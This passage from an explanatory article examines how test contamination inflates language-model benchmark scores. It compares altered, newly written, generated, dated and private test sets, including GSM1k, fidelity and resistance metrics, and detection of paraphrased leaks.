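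Even a large excess fall needs a check for other causes. The tester can separate poor calculation from poor reasoning by letting the computer do the arithmetic, and can change the prompt's format to see whether the model depends on a particular layout. The tester should also look at the wrong answers. A model that has memorised the test will often give the original's answer to the variant, which is unlikely to happen by chance when the answer is a number. Huang and colleagues found that these cases made up less than 10% of the errors for all but three of the 18 models. On the hard variants, the exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share can be high for strong models because they make fewer careless mistakes, and a model can also give the old answer because it overlooked the new condition, as Claude did with the round table.

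If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have seen the variants too. GSM-Symbolic's templates and 5,000 generated questions have been public since 2024, so a model trained later could have learnt from them. Putting new numbers into the templates stops a model from reusing stored answers, but it could still benefit from having practised on the same 100 problems with thousands of other numbers.

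## Can altered questions take the place of newly written ones?

Writing new questions is the surest way to avoid memorised answers, but it is expensive for hard subjects. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its lead author, David Rein, says in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* (2024), a post on an NYU website, that it cost about $120,000, not counting his own salary. That is roughly $270 per question in the final set. Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and each question took about two hours of paid time: half an hour to write it, half an hour for two other experts to check it, and an hour for three non-experts to attempt it. At 80% accuracy, 448 questions give a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions and cost about $480,000.

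Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in more than 100 subjects, had a prize pool of $500,000. Scale AI, the data company that organised it with the Center for AI Safety, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Epoch AI counts 2,500 questions in the set, so the prizes averaged $200 a question. That understates the cost, because at most 550 questions won money and many contributors worked for the chance of co-authorship.

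A language model can reword a whole benchmark without any expert time, and the old answer key usually still applies. Rein warns that shortcuts such as having models generate questions often damage a test's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). So the time saved is worthwhile only if a score on altered questions means roughly what a score on new ones would.

### GSM1k, a newly written counterpart of GSM8K

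New questions cost less to write in school maths than in graduate physics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that take a given number of steps, then wrote a new one that takes the same number. Other annotators solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. An audit removed 44 more. The remaining answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team dropped another 170 problems to match the sizes, a correction that GSM-Symbolic's variants lacked.

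Several checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k are about equally hard. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, but only 14 people took part, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets, but both models are weak at maths, so their scores are poor evidence of difficulty.

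Models scored up to eight points lower on the newly written questions of GSM1k than on GSM8K. The two test sets have 1,205 and 1,319 questions, so for a model with 80% accuracy, chance can produce a difference of up to about three points. The largest drops are therefore real, but chance could explain a two-point drop in a single model. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new questions, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost six points, solved more than half of the new problems.

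Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues think Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Such a model also gains little from memorising the test, because it would have got most questions right anyway.

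They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger falls in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract calls this figure a squared correlation, which would imply a correlation of 0.6, but the other rank measure in the same analysis, Kendall's τ, is 0.29, which fits 0.36 better.) The Llemma models were an exception, since they assigned the text a very high probability and their accuracy hardly fell. Math-Shepherd, a maths model trained with synthetic data, had one of the largest falls despite assigning the text a fairly low probability. So memorising the test is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on data made to resemble GSM8K, or kept whichever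 version of a model scored best on it, which is the selection effect of a reused test.

Even when the question sets are carefully matched, a fall in accuracy can have other explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the fall on GSM1k is equally consistent with imperfect matching, or with models having learnt GSM8K's surface conventions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the study's design cannot guarantee that no model had seen GSM1k before.

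GSM1k was useful for less than a year. Scale AI kept all but 50 questions private and promised to publish the rest once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or by June 2025 at the latest. The best models soon scored between 95% and 97% on Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, and the company marked it as deprecated in January 2025, eight months after the paper appeared. The test set is now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so any later model may have been trained on it.

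### Fidelity and resistance

GSM1k compares old questions with new ones. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test whether altered questions can do the same job. They argue that comparing average accuracies isn't enough, even with a clean model for reference. The contaminated model may score the same on the altered questions as the clean model does on the originals, yet the two may have answered different questions correctly.

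They therefore compare results question by question. Let M be a clean model, D the original test, Mᴰ the same model after training on D, and Dˢ the altered test. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. H is the share of places in which two lists differ. Then

$$\text{fidelity}=1-H\bigl(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\bigr)$$

$$\text{resistance}=1-H\bigl(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\bigr)$$

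Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right before and after the alteration. Resistance is high if training on the original test barely changes the model's results on the altered test.

Suppose a clean model's results on five questions are 11000, where 1 is a correct answer, and its results on the altered versions are 11010. A contaminated model's results on the altered versions are 11110. The clean model's two sets of results differ only on the fourth question, so fidelity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The two models' results on the altered versions differ only on the third, so resistance is also 0.8. But the contaminated model scores 80% on the altered versions, while the clean model scored 40% on the originals. Half of the difference arose because the alteration made the fourth question easier, and half because the contaminated model had seen the original of the third.

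If the contaminated model's results were 00011 instead, its accuracy would be 40%, the same as the clean model's original score. Judged by average accuracy, the alteration would count as a success, even though the two models' results match on only one of the five questions.

Sun and colleagues started with 14 open models and kept the ten that passed three tests for contamination. The models have 3 to 34 billion weights. The study used five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K, and RepliQA, whose questions concern invented people and places. They contaminated the model in each of the 50 pairs of model and benchmark in two ways. The mild version trained the model once on three copies of the test mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples, and the intensive version trained it on the test alone for three passes.

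Of the 20 ways of altering questions, 16 keep the meaning. These include typing errors, synonyms, translation, extra answer options and several combinations. In the other four, a language model writes a new question based on the old one and supplies the answer. The table shows some of the results under intensive contamination, averaged over the ten models. "Combined rewrite" (called MPA in the paper) adds context to the question and rewords it. If the question has answer options, it also rewords, extends and shuffles them. "Recall question" is a new question about the same basic facts.

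| Alteration | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.737 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.864 | 0.742 | 0.964 | 0.688 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 | 0.742 | 0.750 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| Combined rewrite | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.957 | 0.803 |
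| Recall question | 0.655 | 0.965 | – | – | – | – |

None of the 16 meaning-preserving methods had significantly higher resistance than the unaltered test on all five benchmarks. Small edits such as synonyms barely raised resistance, and the heavier rewrites that raised it on some benchmarks lowered fidelity. All four methods that change the meaning had clearly higher resistance than the unaltered test, but they had low fidelity, and Sun and colleagues could run them only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. No method did well on both resistance and fidelity across the benchmarks.

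Both of translation's scores on RepliQA are about 0.96, but the fidelity score is weak evidence that translation works. Contamination raised one model's accuracy on RepliQA by 92.9 points, so that model got at most 7.1% of the questions right before contamination. If a model gets almost everything wrong both before and after an alteration, its two sets of results will nearly match whatever the alteration did.

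Low fidelity can come from a faulty question. One original TruthfulQA question asks at what age you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. The combined rewrite set the question in the United States, which made that answer wrong. Low fidelity can also come from models' sensitivity to wording. Typing errors alone changed the clean models' results on 13% of GSM8K questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording changes results in both directions and that this sensitivity can look like contamination.

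But newly written questions would also have low fidelity. Suppose a clean model gets 80% right on two unrelated sets of equally hard questions, and the tester pairs the questions at random. The results agree when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A good new test would therefore have a fidelity of 0.68, close to the 0.655 to 0.696 that the four meaning-changing methods scored on MMLU. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that low fidelity doesn't prove a test is bad. An altered set only has to be equally hard on average to estimate accuracy on new questions.

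Resistance also has a weakness, because it falls both when training supplies correct answers and when training spoils answers the model already had right. After mild contamination with GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B solved only 86% of the questions it had solved before. Some of the drop in resistance therefore comes from the ordinary disturbance of further training. A control model trained for as long on unrelated text would show how much, but the design doesn't include one.

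Some of the models treated as clean may have been contaminated. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports GSM8K contamination scores for four small models, all far above the 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model. One of the four, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is among Sun and colleagues' ten models. If that is right, some of the clean results on GSM8K already include memorised answers, and the measured effect of contamination there is too small.

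### Training on reworded questions

Leakage can also happen when the training data contain reworded questions and the test uses the originals. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, call this variant contamination. They used GPT-4o to rewrite questions from two hard benchmarks, Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA, by changing the names, the setting, the numbers or the order of the story. After training on the rewritten questions, Qwen and Llama models scored significantly higher on the original benchmarks, although no original question was in the training data.

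Training on rephrased test questions can raise scores a lot. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained this way matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) directly compared exact and paraphrased leaks. They trained three small models on 660 of GSM8K's test questions, either word for word or paraphrased with the same numbers, and tested them on the originals. For each question they drew 50 answers and compared the share that was right with a clean model's share.

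Training on the exact questions shifted these shares by an average of 33, 31 and 21 percentage points for Llama-2, Gemma and Pythia. Training on paraphrases shifted them by 25, 22 and 19 points, so paraphrasing removed between a tenth and a third of the effect. The averages count shifts in either direction, so they don't measure gains in accuracy, and they give equal weight to groups of easy and hard questions. The result also bears on altered tests, because a model tested on a paraphrase of a question it trained on is in much the same position as one trained on the paraphrase and tested on the original.

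Changing the numbers is a less clear case. Liang and colleagues count a problem with new numbers as an equivalent variant, although a model that trained on it has only practised the method, as a pupil does with a textbook. The model's score is then accurate for problems of the same type, but too high as an estimate of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

Reworded leaks are hard to detect. On SuperGPQA, seven existing detectors had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.54 after one pass of training, about as good as guessing or worse. Liang and colleagues' own method draws 50 answers to a question and measures how much the probabilities of the least likely words vary between answers. A model trained on a variant of the question tends to switch between reproducing memorised text and generating new text, which increases the variation. In the same setting, this method's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77, so it would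 rank a clean question as more likely to have leaked than a leaked one about a quarter of the time. That is too often to decide whether a particular question has leaked. Sun and colleagues chose their clean models with detectors of the older kind, which could have missed paraphrased leaks.

Some researchers perturb the model while it answers instead of altering the questions. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, add small changes to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, using a less contaminated reference model as a guide. Hou and colleagues make the next word less likely whenever an answer starts to follow the model's own most probable answer. For Llama-2, this cut the average shift from 33 points to 19, the best result among the methods they compared. An earlier method, LNE-blocking, brought average accuracy to within about two points of the clean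 model's. Individual questions were still off by 19 points on average, but these errors largely cancelled out in the overall average because the method suppressed some answers too much and others too little.

### Accuracy before and after the training cutoff

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training text stops. The model can't have memorised questions from after the cutoff, so if accuracy drops on them, people often conclude that the earlier ones had leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show in *Test of Time* that this drop can appear or disappear depending on how the questions were written.

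One study collected 20,277 maths and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025. A language model, o4-mini, turned theorems from 1,098 of them into 1,643 problems that each had a single definite answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. Eight models with different training cutoffs answered these problems, and their accuracy rose after the cutoff by an average of 2.2 points. The study also tested fill-in-the-blank questions, made by removing five key terms from a paper's abstract and leaving the rest word for word. On these, accuracy fell after the cutoff.

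They repeated the comparison with news items from Wikipedia, first in the original words and then reworded by o4-mini with the same answer options. The table gives the change in accuracy after each model's cutoff, in percentage points. For the papers, the "rewritten" column covers only the physics problems.

| Source and model | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, o4-mini | −0.7 | +3.7 |
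| Papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | +5.1 |
| Papers, Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |

Many of these changes are small. The fill-in questions in the table have 2,000 blanks from 400 papers. If half of the blanks fall on each side of the cutoff, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points. Accuracy fell more, by 3.5 to 5.3 points, for three other models on a separate set of abstracts. GPT-4o mini's accuracy still fell by five points on the reworded Wikipedia questions, so rewriting doesn't always remove the pattern.

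One reading is that rewriting removes the advantage of memory. A model that has seen a paper can complete its sentences, but that may not help it derive a result from the paper's theorem. Zhang, Dev and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using 40 papers from that data. They ranked 10,000 documents with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in questions but for only 7 of the 40 rewritten ones. On this reading, a rewritten question is almost as good as a new one, even if the model has trained on its source.

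The other reading is that rewriting only hides signs of contamination. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points after the cutoff, which suggests that the later questions were easier, since a cutoff can't make a model better at what comes after it. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that recent preprints may contain more trivial results. If the later questions were four points easier and memory was worth two points on the earlier ones, accuracy would still rise by two points, hiding the contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a fall doesn't rule out contamination.

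The experiments with deliberate contamination help here because they compare the same model before and after it is trained on the test. Hou and colleagues found that paraphrasing the questions left most of the benefit of memory in place, and Sun and colleagues found the same with synonyms. Questions that ask for something different about the same material had a resistance of 0.89 to 0.98. So the first reading is probably right for the problems made from theorems, which differ greatly from anything in the papers, and the second is more likely for reworded questions with the same answer. The disappearance of a fall at the cutoff doesn't settle the matter in either case. A detector that searches for memorised text can also find nothing in a rewritten test when memory still helps the model. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* reports a contamination score of 78.1% for one model on GSM8K and 0% on GSM8K+,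 a slightly altered version, and takes this as proof that the model had memorised the original wording. Memory may still have raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K+.

### Generated, dated and private tests

Some tests use programs to generate new questions, which avoids paying experts for each one. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) has 44 tasks, from basic arithmetic to hard puzzles with many constraints, and its programs generate the problems and calculate the answers. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so if a model had trained on a million random problems from one task, the chance that a new random one was among them would be less than one in a billion. These problems are fresh labelled data in the strict sense, and they cost almost nothing.

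A high score on generated problems shows only that the model does well on problems from that generator. The generator is public, so a developer can train on as many of its problems as they like. Zhang, Da and colleagues similarly object that tests which only change the numbers in existing questions cover a tiny part of the range of possible problems. Results also depend on whether the model can use tools. In BeyondBench, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8% without them, and the smaller GPT-5 nano's fell by 44%, so the same questions can measure reasoning either with or without a computer's help.

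Dated tests use questions that other people publish anyway. LiveCodeBench collects programming competition problems with their release dates, so a tester can use only those released after a model's cutoff. The questions are realistic and the tester doesn't have to write them, but few are new enough to test a recent model. The first release had 400 problems from 11 months, or about 36 a month. A model with a cutoff three months before the end of that period would have about 110 unseen problems, and at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of error would be about nine points either way.

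Difficulty can also drift from month to month, so a low score on recent problems may only mean that those problems were harder. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems without changing their solutions. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop in performance after their training cutoffs. A drop caused by harder problems would probably have survived the rewriting, so memorisation is a more likely cause. But rewriting can also change how hard a problem is to understand, and the experiment included no model known to be uncontaminated.

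Private tests keep hand-written questions out of training data for longer. But to score a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. For GSM1k, Scale AI relied on its belief that companies don't usually train on such queries, and also kept back a few questions that it never sent. If a model later did much better on the questions it had received than on the reserved ones, that would point to a leak. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam published most of their questions but, as Scale AI announced, also held back a small subset for later evaluations. One drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Rein estimates that up to 26% of the questions first written for GPQA, before filtering, may be flawed.

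Evaluators still use all of these methods in 2026, and none has replaced the old public tests. *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, from October 2026, evaluates its method on GSM8K and MATH despite finding strong signs of contamination in both, and adds the altered GSM8K+ as a check. A small private set of new questions can make such a check much more informative. 100 new questions would cost about $27,000 at GPQA's price, and would measure a model with 80% accuracy to within about eight points either way. A set that size can show that an altered test overstates a model's accuracy by 15 points, but can't detect an overstatement of three.
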